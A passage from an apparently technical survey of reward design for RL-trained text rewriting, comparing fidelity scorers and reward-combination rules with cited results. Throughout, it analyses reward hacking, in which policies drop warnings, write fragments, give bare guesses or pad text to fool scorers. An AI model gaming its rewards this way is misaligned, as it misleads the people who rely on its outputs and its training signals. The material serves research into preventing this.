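R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ.

The threshold τ was set to the minimum adequate similarity that the model had reached after brief supervised training. With τ = 0.8, for example, a similarity of 0.85 earns a reward of 0.25 and one of 0.95 earns 0.75, so a difference of 0.1 in similarity becomes a difference of 0.5 in reward. Any output below the threshold earns nothing.

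Zhang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on Tibetan, a language with little training data. They added a second reward, for writing in a single language, because their multilingual embeddings gave high scores to outputs that mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The table compares the resulting model with the briefly trained starting model and a model given supervised training on all the data.

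| | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Full supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: similarity to reference | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Translation: BLEU | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Headlines: similarity to reference | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Headlines: word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Word overlap also rose, although the reward did not include it, so the model clearly learned something from the reward. Full supervised training did better on every measure in the table, and a GPT-5.2 judge also preferred its translations, by 59 per cent to 34. For headlines, where many different answers can be good, the judge preferred reinforcement learning by 51 per cent to 35. The translation model trained by reinforcement learning also kept more of its Chinese reading ability. Replacing the embedding score with BLEU lowered the final similarity from 0.72 to 0.64, but that comparison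 favours the embedding reward, which trained the model for similarity. None of these experiments removed the threshold.

Rescaling can't correct a score that puts rewrites in the wrong order. One model gave Cao's paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Rescaling with τ = 0.8 turns these scores into 0.10 and 0.70, which makes the gap in the negation's favor five times larger.

### Token matching with BERTScore

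BERTScore compares texts token by token, using contextual embeddings, which represent each token in light of the words around it. For each token in one text, it finds the most similar token in the other, then averages these similarities. The average can run over either text:

precision = average over rewrite tokens y_j of max_i cos(y_j, x_i)

recall = average over source tokens x_i of max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

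F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls if the rewrite contains something with no close match in the source, and recall falls if the source contains something with no close match in the rewrite. In the shortened notice, each of the seven remaining words matches the source almost perfectly, so precision is close to 1. If the closest matches for the eight missing words score only 0.6, recall falls to 0.79 and F1 to 0.88.

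Whether an omission lowers the score therefore depends on which average is used. The consistency reward in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (Gu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses only the average over the rewrite's tokens. A policy trained with it could drop the warning about the rash and lose very little reward.

Both averages have difficulty detecting small edits, because every unchanged token still has a match. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that reports of a 2 per cent and a 20 per cent rise in revenue received a similarity score of 0.97. A 4 per cent rise scored as more similar to a 40 per cent rise than to a 3.56 per cent rise. The researchers suggest that the tokeniser breaks 3.56 into pieces, while 4 matches 40 because they look alike.

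BERTScore detects some numerical differences. When Huang and colleagues replaced a number in a sentence with many random values, BERTScore scored the nearest value above the farthest 92 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent when they compared number changes across different sentences and used subtler edits, such as shifting a date or adding a decimal place. A version of BERT with further training on financial text did no better. Ranking rewrites of a single source is harder than the task on which BERTScore did well, because the rewrites differ in wording as well as numbers.

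BERTScore values also cluster near the top of their range. A common correction, which *COMPASS* (2026) describes, rescales them against a baseline from a large text collection such as Common Crawl. Rescaling makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't change their order.

### Metrics that learn from human ratings

BLEURT and COMET are neural models trained to predict human quality ratings (*Rethinking Communication Metrics*, 2026). BLEURT compares a text with a reference. COMET was built for translation, and its standard version takes the source, the translation and a reference as inputs. Both produce scores with a trained network rather than a simple formula like BLEU's. In principle, such a metric can learn that a missing "not" matters more than a missing "very" if its training data contains enough such errors.

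In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested xCOMET and MetricX, two of the strongest recent metrics, on translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. They kept each translation fixed and introduced errors into the human reference, so a good metric's score should fall. Reversing the meaning of the reference's main verb raised the score in only 7 per cent of cases for xCOMET and 4 per cent for MetricX. BERTScore was comparable, at 5 per cent.

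Reversing the reference's meaning with a negation lowered the metrics' scores only slightly. Putting typing errors into 30 per cent of the reference lowered them three to six times as much. In a composite reward, such a small drop may not keep the policy from reversing the meaning, even if the metric almost always ranks the faithful version above the negated one.

Names caused more trouble. Swapping them raised the xCOMET score in 27 per cent of cases and the MetricX score in 23 per cent, and the rates were higher when the text contained few names. But the swaps also raised BERTScore in 95 per cent of cases and a character-overlap score in 98 per cent. These increases are hard to explain, because a translation with the right name should share less text with a reference containing the wrong one, and they make the results for names less convincing than those for negation.

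Scorers can also behave differently across languages. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) tested metrics on Indian languages and found that added negation affected COMET and BERTScore most in Tamil and Telugu. A designer who uses one of these metrics in another language should repeat the tests in that language.

### Entailment in both directions

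An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second is true if the first is. Researchers train these models on labelled pairs that include contradictions, so the models should be better suited to detecting negations and changed numbers than a similarity measure.

Entailment has a direction. The full notice entails the shortened one, because anyone who accepts the full instructions must accept the part about the tablets. The shortened notice doesn't entail the full one, because it leaves out the rash. A fidelity scorer can therefore check both directions and keep the lower result:

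r_fidelity = min[P(source entails rewrite), P(rewrite entails source)]

Checking whether the source entails the rewrite catches additions, and checking whether the rewrite entails the source catches omissions. A faithful paraphrase should pass both checks, while a rewrite that adds a negation or changes a dose should fail both.

This strictness can be a problem for empathetic rewriting. A rewrite might add "I'm sorry you're feeling unwell", which the source doesn't entail but the designer may want. Entailment also applies most naturally to statements, and many of the therapy chatbot's lines are questions, which are neither true nor false.

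Accuracy can also drop on unfamiliar text. Frias tried an entailment model in place of cosine similarity. It ranked faithful rewrites above altered ones 83 per cent of the time on the first set of instructions, but only 53 per cent on the separately written set. With so few examples, the true figure for the second set could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 71 per cent. Still, the result gives no reason to trust the model without testing it on the texts it will score.

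### What an entailment reward did to summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tested how well such a reward works in training. They trained models to summarise BBC articles in a single sentence and rewarded summaries that the article entailed. The reward for a complete summary was in effect

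r = (1 − α) × log P(article entails summary) − α × (drift from the starting model).

The drift term is a KL penalty, and α sets its share of the total. The logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero, unlike the Mandarin chatbot's logit, so the policy gets almost no further reward once the entailment model's probability is close to one.

The table shows the results for the largest model, which had 11 billion parameters. The two trained versions also used different sampling temperatures, so α isn't the only difference between them.

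| | Starting model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the entailment model | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Fully supported by the article, according to people | 27% | 39% | 57% |
| Salient, according to people | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of words that also appear in the article | 69% | 72% | 75% |

Human raters confirmed that the summaries had become more faithful and found them better at capturing what was important. A separate automatic measure, based on answering questions about the text, rose from 41 to 55. The improvement was therefore not just an artefact of the entailment model.

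Part of this gain came from summaries that contained less information. With α = 0.1, the summaries were 18 per cent shorter. They also took slightly more of their words from the article, but the average run of copied words remained very short. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's classification of a summary changed during training. In 27, the policy had removed a detail, such as the offence for which two people had been arrested, and in 13 it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one. A much smaller policy, with 220 million parameters, produced summaries about half as long as the references.

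If a reward checks only whether the article supports the summary, removing details is a safe way to satisfy it, because a text with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. A summary can often leave details out, but a rewritten medical notice must keep its warning. A reward for rewriting would also need to check whether the rewrite supports the claims in the original, which Roit and colleagues didn't do.

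The entailment model also missed many errors. It accepted 95 per cent of the summaries, while people told to reject even slight deviations accepted 57 per cent. Among 39 summaries that people rejected, 28 contained small additions, mostly names, numbers, places or job titles missing from the article. The entailment model had accepted most of these. One summary correctly called a man the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. Roit and colleagues suggest that the entailment model may rely on world knowledge as well as the text.

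### A language model as judge

A general language model can act as the scorer if a designer gives it the source, the rewrite and instructions for rating how well the meaning survived. The formula (rating − 1) / 4 converts a rating from 1 to 5 into a reward between 0 and 1. A capable model should detect all three faulty notices. The designer can also specify distinctions that the other scorers can't make, such as allowing added sympathy but treating any change of dose as a complete failure.

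Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether judges could rank answers by how many errors they contained. For each of 100 questions, they produced a correct answer and four increasingly wrong versions. They compared judges that give a single rating with a method that splits the answer and a correct reference into separate claims, then uses an entailment model to check the claims one by one.

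The judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.86 with the true order, where 1 is perfect. The claim-by-claim methods reached 0.94 to 0.96. All six judges were small or older models, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. The comparison of methods is more informative because Llama 3.3 70B was used in both. It reached 0.86 as a judge, but 0.94 when it only split the text into claims for an entailment model to check.

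The clinic's notice contains roughly five claims: take tablets, take two, take them with food, take them each morning, and call if the rash spreads. The changed dose makes one of the five wrong, and the shortened notice keeps four. This method can show which part of the message failed. But it gives every claim equal weight, so in a leaflet with 50 claims, a dangerous dose would lower the score by only 2 per cent.

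A scorer can track errors accurately and still be easy to fool. Ramprasad and Wallace, cited by Gharsallah and colleagues, raised the scores of two specialised entailment models by appending empty phrases such as "the document discusses". Language-model judges resisted this better, but Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* that judges tend to favour longer answers. Judges also take a lot of compute in GRPO, which needs a score for several rewrites of every source. When Pappone and colleagues used a judge's ratings as the training reward, the results were worse and more variable than with embeddings.

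### Fidelity to the source or to a reference

Most of these scorers can compare the rewrite with either the source text or a reference, which is a human-written example of a good answer. Pappone et al. and Zhang et al. used references, while Roit et al. used the source.

The source text is always available and defines the meaning that should survive, but if rewrites are compared with it, copying it earns the highest score. Copying no longer earns the highest score if they are compared with a reference rewrite, which already has the desired style. However, someone has to write a reference for every training example, and each one shows only one of many good rewrites.

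Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that rewarding closeness to a single answer can make a model's answers worse. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions. GPT-4 judged 53 per cent of its answers to be good before training, but only 48 per cent after training with BERTScore against the reference as the reward, and 41 per cent with word overlap. The share rose to 71 per cent with PrefBERT, a small model trained on quality ratings to compare an answer with a reference. All three rewards used the same references, so the method of comparison mattered a great deal. Rewriting leaves less freedom than open-ended answering, so rewarding closeness to a reference may do less harm there.

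References can also be wrong. Roit and colleagues' raters found that the source article fully supported only 24 per cent of the human reference summaries, a lower share than for any model they rated. In the annotated translation sets that Kim and colleagues reviewed, between 19 and 87 per cent of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair and year. A reward for matching such references trains the policy to reproduce their errors. If the clinic's reference notice leaves out the warning about the rash, a rewrite that omits the warning will score higher than one that keeps it.

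## Combining the proxy reward with the fidelity term

Each update uses a single number per rewrite, so the designer has to combine the proxy reward and the fidelity score. The rule for combining them determines how much meaning the policy can lose in exchange for a higher proxy score, and how much it can learn from a batch of bad rewrites.

The table applies three rules to invented scores for rewrites of the therapy chatbot's question about distress. Empathy (e) and fidelity (f) are each scored from 0 to 1.

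| Rewrite | e | f | Product | Harmonic mean | Gate at f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warm and faithful | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B: generic comfort | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0 |
| C: copy of the source | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The designer wants A, and A wins comfortably under all three.

### Weighted sums

Under the weighted sum e + w × f, B scores highest if w is below 0.3, A if w is between 0.3 and 5, and C if w is above 5. A gain of 0.1 × w in empathy always offsets a loss of 0.1 in fidelity, even when fidelity is already low.

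Gu and colleagues used a weighted sum for style transfer. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) used one to train Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite English text so that it becomes harder to translate. The fidelity term is 0.5 if the cosine similarity to the source is at least 0.70 and -0.5 otherwise. Its weight is 0.8, so a rewrite that misses the threshold loses 0.8 of reward compared with one that meets it. The difficulty term adds five times the drop in estimated translation quality, up to a limit. Losing the meaning therefore increases the total reward if it lowers the estimate by more than a further 0.16. The best model's rewrites lowered average translation quality by only 0.15, from 0.63 to 0.48, so a further 0.16 was probably hard to achieve. A designer can do this calculation for any weighted sum before training starts.

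If the fidelity term rises smoothly with similarity, it keeps rewarding closeness to the source even among rewrites that preserve the meaning. Suppose every rewrite in a group scores 0.80 for empathy and between 0.88 and 0.94 for fidelity. All of them may be faithful, but the update favours the one closest to the source's wording, and many such updates push the model towards copying. Zogaj and colleagues chose a constant fidelity reward above the threshold for this reason.

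Another option is to penalise copying directly. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the output is identical to the source but the reference simplification isn't. In the example, the same deduction would raise the weight at which C overtakes A from 5 to 10. However, the penalty applies only to exact copies, so changing one word avoids it.

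In *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to disguise who wrote a text. They used a weighted sum of five rewards, with more terms in conflict. One is BERTScore against the source, and another penalises names and places that survive the rewrite. In a published example, the source is a review of a quiet neighbourhood bar. In the rewrite, it becomes "a concealed residential gathering spot" and is never identified as a bar. The reviewer imagines newcomers who miss their "nasty days" at another venue, but in the rewrite they yearn for refinement.

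Even so, average BERTScore on this dataset rose from 0.90 before training to 0.92 after. The example alone isn't enough to tell whether the fidelity term had too little weight or BERTScore didn't detect the damage. Shi and colleagues kept their weights fixed and suggest adjustable weights as future work.

### Products and harmonic means

A product rewards a rewrite only to the extent that both scores are high:

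r = e × f

The product of the two scores can't exceed the lower one, so B would get 0.30 even with perfect empathy. The trade-off is proportional, so halving fidelity raises the product only if empathy more than doubles. At B's scores, a small gain in fidelity raises the product about three times as much as an equal gain in empathy.

The harmonic mean is stricter about imbalance:

r = 2 × e × f / (e + f)

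Under the product rule, a small gain in fidelity at B's scores raises the reward almost 11 times as much as an equal gain in empathy. The designer can also add weights to either rule. If the designer raises fidelity to a power k before multiplying, A wins for any k between about 0.2 and 9, a wider range than the sum allows.

This advantage depends on the fidelity scorer using its full range. Cosine similarities often cluster near the top, so a real scorer might give A 0.97 and B 0.85 instead of 0.90 and 0.30. The products are then 0.78 for A and 0.83 for B, so generic comfort again gets the higher reward. Scores that can be negative cause a different problem, because two negative logits, like those in the Mandarin chatbot's reward, would multiply to a positive reward.

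Luo and colleagues used a weighted harmonic mean for style transfer:

r = (1 + β²) × f × s / (β² × f + s)

Here s is the style score, and their setting of β = 0.5 favours fidelity. With empathy as the style score, A would get 0.88, B 0.35 and C 0.68, so the copy becomes much more competitive. Their f is a reconstruction probability, which can be tiny even for a faithful paraphrase. If f is 0.00003, the reward is almost exactly 1.25 × f whether the style score is 0.5 or 0.9, so the style term has no practical effect. A harmonic mean can balance the two scores only if their scales are comparable.

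Multiplying the scores also weakens the learning signal when either one is close to zero. If every rewrite in a batch has a fidelity of 0.05, raising empathy from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.02 to the reward. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which restores the size of the update but also amplifies any noise in the scores.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026), which trains models to reason efficiently, softens the product by limiting how far each factor can fall. The equivalent for rewriting is

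r = e × [1 − λ × (1 − f)], with λ below 1.

At λ = 0.8, A gets 0.74, B gets 0.43 and C gets 0.30. The signal no longer vanishes at zero fidelity, but a rewrite that loses all of the meaning still gets a fifth of its empathy reward.

### The product reward in Keep It Simple

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, trained GPT-2 to simplify news paragraphs without example simplifications. Their reward was the product of scores for simplicity, fluency and salience, their name for fidelity. To measure salience, they had a separate model read the simplified text and try to restore the roughly 40 per cent of words blanked out of the original. The more words it restored, the more information the rewrite must have kept.

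The reward also includes two guardrails, either of which can set the whole product to zero. The first does so if the rewrite is less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times as long as the original. The second does so if the rewrite names a person, place or organisation that the original doesn't. The second blocks many invented details, but it would also reject a harmless change from La Paz to Bolivia.

The vocabulary score measures simplicity against a target, which is how much more common the new words typically are than the ones they replace in human simplifications. The score is highest at this target and falls if the policy goes further, which limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting the proxy.

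Simplicity and fluency each have two parts, so there are five graded factors in all. These are multiplied together, so a candidate that scores 0.8 on each earns only 0.33. The policy wrote eight candidates for each paragraph, and the update favoured those with above-average rewards. This resembles GRPO without the division by the rewards' standard deviation, so small rewards lead to small updates.

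The resulting model scored 0.709 on SARI, a standard measure of simplification, against 0.677 for the best earlier system in the comparison. Laban and colleagues also asked crowd workers to read news stories and answer questions about them, and the workers had to resubmit until every answer was right. Readers of the model's versions took 143 seconds on average, 18 per cent less than the 174 seconds for the originals. They needed about as many attempts (4.1 against 4.2), so the rewrites had probably kept most of the facts needed to answer the questions. Much of the time was saved because the texts were shorter. After adjusting for length, the speed-up was 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for simplifications by professional editors.

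The rewrites still lost some meaning. One story reported that 54 of 70 summer camps "were held virtually", and the model changed this to "were held mostly". The new sentence adds no names and is about the same length, so neither guardrail could catch the error. The rewrites also scored 0.64 for salience, compared with 0.75 for the human versions.

The ablation only weakly supports the fidelity term. Without the salience reward, salience rose from 0.64 to 0.70, probably because the outputs were about as long as the originals instead of 15 per cent shorter. Laban and colleagues never replaced the product with a sum, so we can't tell from their results how much the product itself contributed.

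### Gates

A gate pays the proxy reward only if the fidelity score reaches a threshold τ:

r = e if f ≥ τ, and r = 0 otherwise

A higher empathy score does not help a rewrite whose fidelity is below the threshold. Above the threshold, extra fidelity does not increase the reward, so the policy can trade any margin for more empathy. With τ = 0.7, a rewrite with scores of (0.88, 0.71) beats A, although A scores higher under both the product and an equally weighted sum. The designer should therefore set τ at the lowest fidelity that would be acceptable in every rewrite, because training may push rewrites down to that level.

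The gate also needs a scorer that separates good rewrites from bad ones at the threshold, which cosine similarity could not do in Frias's tests.

If every rewrite in a group fails the gate, they all get zero reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that source text. If 5 per cent of a policy's rewrites pass, a group of eight will contain no passing rewrite 66 per cent of the time, and a group of 16 will contain none 44 per cent of the time. Larger groups help, but it is usually more efficient to begin with supervised training on good examples, so that the policy's rewrites often pass from the start.

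Zhang and colleagues used a rescaled similarity reward for Tibetan that combines a gate with a smooth reward. This preserves the model's incentive to improve fidelity beyond the minimum, but it also brings back the incentive to match the wording of the comparison text.

### A weight that adjusts during training

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can choose a minimum for average fidelity and let training find the weight. The aim is to maximise average empathy, E[e], subject to E[f] ≥ θ. The usual method gives the policy the reward e + μ × f and updates the weight μ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, as training proceeds:

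μ ← max(0, μ + η × (θ − E[f]))

The step size η controls how fast the weight μ changes. The weight rises when fidelity is too low and falls when fidelity is higher than necessary, so that empathy has more influence again.

Suppose θ is 0.7 and μ starts at zero. B scores higher at first, so average fidelity falls to 0.3, which is 0.4 below the minimum. μ then rises until it passes 0.3, where A starts to score higher than B. Once the policy switches to A, fidelity is 0.2 above the minimum, so μ falls again, but only half as fast as it rose. A policy that could switch instantly would spend about two thirds of training on A and one third on B. A real policy changes more gradually, but it can also swing between the two.

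Writing B one third of the time and A otherwise gives an average fidelity of 0.7, which exactly meets the constraint, and an average empathy of 0.86, higher than A's 0.80. In a therapy chatbot, one rewrite in three would then drop the question. A designer could instead limit the share of rewrites that fall below a minimum fidelity, though some could still fall below it.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to keep each reward from rising past the point where it stops being useful. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line in everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with the human reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. When they trained on either reward alone, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They estimated that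 the best combination of reward values was 0.23 for overlap and 0.48 for intent.

They then trained the policy to reach both values while staying as close as possible to the starting model. In their most successful version, a multiplier could become negative, which pushed a reward back down if it exceeded its target. Over five runs, this version reached a higher evaluation score than PPO with fixed weights, even though they had chosen those weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when they tripled the length of training. Moving both targets up or down by 10 per cent made the results worse.

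The evaluation score averaged six automatic measures of word overlap and variety, and no person judged the replies. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures because training on the two rewards eventually lowered them. The method also needs some access to a trusted evaluation to find the targets. For rewriting, that could mean periodically asking people whether the rewritten text keeps the original meaning.

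In one of their other versions, the multipliers and rewards oscillated through training, as described above. The theory guarantees only that the averages over training converge, so the final policy may be bad. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update to make the final policy converge as well.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the constraint is violated. In the example, the objective would be

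E[e] − λ × max(0, θ − E[f]).

Any λ above 0.3 gives the same best mixture of A and B, so the designer only needs a large enough value. Multipliers are still used, however, as in *IR³* (2026), which describes one as a thermostat and uses it to cap the reward that a policy earns from features linked to reward hacking.

The weight can follow a preset schedule, which doesn't require measuring a constraint. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that was rewarded for the quality of both its individual steps and the finished edit. With a fixed weight on the steps, the step reward kept rising while the edits got worse, and 44 per cent of attempts hit a cut-off. Reducing that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 restored the average score on three of the four task types to 0.568, slightly above the 0.559 from rewarding the finished edit alone.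 For rewriting, the equivalent schedule would reduce the weight on empathy late in training. Reducing the weight on fidelity would lead to generic comfort being rewarded again.

### A direct comparison of the rules

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained the same models under several rules for combining two rewards. The main reward was for answering a maths problem correctly, and the other was for responding in fewer than 200 tokens. Neither reward measures fidelity, but the conflict is similar, because a short response is much easier to produce than a correct one. The table shows how many problems two Qwen3 models solved in at least one of four attempts.

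| Training reward | Solved, 1.7B model | Solved, 4B model | Average tokens, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14% | 8% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 48% | 63% | 310 |
| Equally weighted sum | 14% | 22% | 9 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 20% | 21% | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 14% | 22% | 9 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 14% | 22% | 9 |
| Gate on correctness | 45% | 58% | 175 |

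The 4B model learned to state a bare guess of about nine tokens under every rule except the gate. Li and colleagues proved in a simplified model that GRPO moves towards the easier reward under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit when only one is achieved. In rewriting, a model can easily earn the fidelity reward by copying or the empathy reward by offering generic comfort. Which way training fails may therefore depend on which of these the starting model does more reliably.

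Taking the lower of the two rewards, which is the same as multiplying them when each is 0 or 1, did not avoid this problem. Short wrong answers get no reward, but neither do long correct ones, and a short guess is sometimes right. For the 4B model, about 21 per cent of the guesses were both correct and short, compared with 12 per cent of responses from the model trained only for correctness, so guessing earned more reward than solving problems at length. The gated model reached 33 per cent, so a better policy existed, but training with the minimum did not find it.

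Li and colleagues' gate gives partial credit for the main goal:

r = R_main × (1 + λ × R_extra) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a correct long answer gets a reward of 0.5, a correct short one gets 1, and a wrong one gets 0. The policy can therefore learn to be correct first and brief later. For rewriting, R_main could be 1 if the fidelity score is at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise, with empathy as the extra reward. A would get 0.90, B 0 and C 0.65. A policy that can't yet write warmly would still learn to keep the meaning. However, A's lead over the copy, C, would shrink from 0.50 under the plain gate to 0.25.

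A second experiment tested whether a weight chosen for one model works for another. Li and colleagues added a reward for negative answers, which are correct for only about 5 per cent of the problems. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 4B model still solved 62 per cent of problems, but the 1.7B model solved 4 per cent and answered almost everything with a negative number. Smaller weights on the added reward only delayed the 1.7B model's collapse. GRPO's normalisation is partly responsible, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that this normalisation also gives more influence to whichever reward varies most.

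The gate had an important advantage in these experiments because a program can check a maths answer against the known solution. A fidelity scorer makes mistakes, and a gate that relies on it rewards the rewrites it wrongly accepts.

### A rewrite that fools both scorers

Suppose the policy learns to produce D, a string of keywords and kind phrases that scores 0.97 for empathy and 0.92 for fidelity. D is useless to a reader, but the product of its scores is 0.89, their harmonic mean is 0.94 and its gated reward is 0.97, all higher than A's. Under the weighted sum, D scores highest for any w between about 0.02 and 8.4. Generic comfort scores highest below that range, and copying scores highest above it. With the constraint at 0.7, the best policy produces D about two thirds of the time and B the rest.

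D scores higher than A on both measures, so any rule that gives a higher reward when both scores rise must rank D above A. Raising the fidelity gate above 0.92 would exclude D, but it would also exclude A, which has a fidelity of 0.90, and leave only the copy.

Laban and colleagues produced a real example when they removed the fluency score from their product of reward scores. The policy began to write fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". Its salience score rose from 0.64 to 0.90, and its SARI score rose from 0.709 to 0.718. The share of paragraphs made easier according to Lexile, a readability measure outside the reward, rose from 72 to 95 per cent. The separate metrics therefore shared the weakness that the policy was exploiting.

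Restoring the fluency score fixed this failure, so an extra scorer can help if it detects what the others miss. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) concludes that several reward models together are harder to fool than one, but that combining them doesn't eliminate reward hacking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that every extra component gives the policy something new to exploit. Laban and colleagues found that a policy could exploit a fixed language model's fluency score, for example by changing capitalisation. They therefore added a classifier trained to tell the policy's paragraphs from real ones, and retrained it after every 2,000 new samples.

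## Why GRPO can ignore the fidelity term

GRPO's update depends only on how the scores differ among rewrites of the same source text. If the empathy scores differ a lot and the fidelity scores differ a little, empathy determines almost all of the update, even if the two scores are added with equal weights in the reward.

### How the spread of scores sets the balance

Write S_g for the total reward of rewrite g, the sum of its separate rewards. GRPO gives that rewrite the advantage

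A_g = (S_g − mean(S)) / std(S),

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group of rewrites sampled for the same source text. The table applies this formula to invented scores for four rewrites of the therapy chatbot's question about distress. The fidelity scores bunch near the top, as cosine similarities tend to.

| Rewrite | Empathy | Fidelity | GRPO advantage | Advantage with each reward normalised first |
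|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the source | 0.30 | 0.97 | −1.40 | −0.49 |
| Slightly softened question | 0.50 | 0.96 | −0.41 | 0.12 |
| Gentle question | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Generic comfort, no question | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.24 | −0.36 |

GRPO reinforces generic comfort most strongly, even though generic comfort has by far the lowest fidelity in the group. This happens because its 0.20 lead over the gentle question in empathy outweighs its 0.07 deficit in fidelity.

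Ichihara and colleagues derived a general formula for this effect in *MO-GRPO*. The correlation between reward i and the advantage is

corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ × σ_i).

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and X_i is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. The proof assumes an unlimited number of samples, but the formula also holds within a finite group if the standard deviations and covariances are computed from that group.

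When the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σ_i / σ. Suppose two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their total then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. The first reward accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance in the advantage.

In rewriting, the covariance is often negative, because warmer rewrites tend to be less faithful to the source. In the table, the correlation between empathy and fidelity is −0.89, and the formula gives a correlation of −0.84 between fidelity and the GRPO advantage. The update therefore favours less faithful rewrites, even though the reward includes a fidelity term. With two rewards, this happens whenever their correlation is negative and its absolute value is greater than the ratio of fidelity's standard deviation to empathy's.

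A weight on the fidelity term multiplies its standard deviation, so a large enough weight can restore the balance. In the table, that weight would be about 6.3. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any summed reward, GRPO in effect multiplies each weight by σ_i / σ. The right weight therefore differs between source texts and changes as the policy changes.

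A reward with a large spread isn't necessarily informative. Ichihara and colleagues tested GRPO on a simple problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards. All three rewards depended on the same underlying quality, but they had very different amounts of random noise. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because the noisiest one dominated the total.

### Normalising each reward first

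MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A_g = Σ_i (R_i,g − mean(R_i)) / std(R_i)

If K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with this advantage. For the two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, both correlations become 0.71. If two rewards have a correlation of ρ, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage, which can't be negative. In the table, this correlation is 0.24 for both empathy and fidelity, and the gentle question gets the highest advantage.

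Normalising first also makes the scale of each reward irrelevant. Multiplying the fidelity score by 10 beforehand changes nothing, so any weight has to be applied after normalisation. MO-GRPO gives every reward the same weight. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this suits equally important objectives better than objectives that differ in importance, such as safety and style.

Unequal weights can bring back the original imbalance. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of training language models to write in English dialects, describes a reward that normalises three scores, then weights dialect at 0.80 and two fidelity scores at 0.10 each. If the three scores were uncorrelated, dialect would have a correlation of 0.98 with the total, and each fidelity score 0.12. Even if the two fidelity scores always agreed, each would have a correlation of only 0.24 with the total.

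Separate normalisation also changes the training objective. A summed reward fixes how much gain in empathy offsets a given loss in fidelity, though that amount may be badly chosen. With separate normalisation, the amount depends on the group, so a loss of 0.01 in fidelity may matter a great deal for one source text and hardly at all for another.

### Readable translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues tested both methods on translation from English, with readability as the proxy reward and BLEURT, a learned metric of translation quality, as the fidelity term. They trained three models of about three billion parameters on data from the 2021 to 2023 WMT translation competitions and tested them on data from 2024. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of its starting model, considering both accuracy and readability. The table shows the results for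 Japanese.

| Starting model | Training | Readability | BLEURT | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GRPO | 0.67 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.60 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.65 → 0.66 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.70 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.65 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 88.8% |

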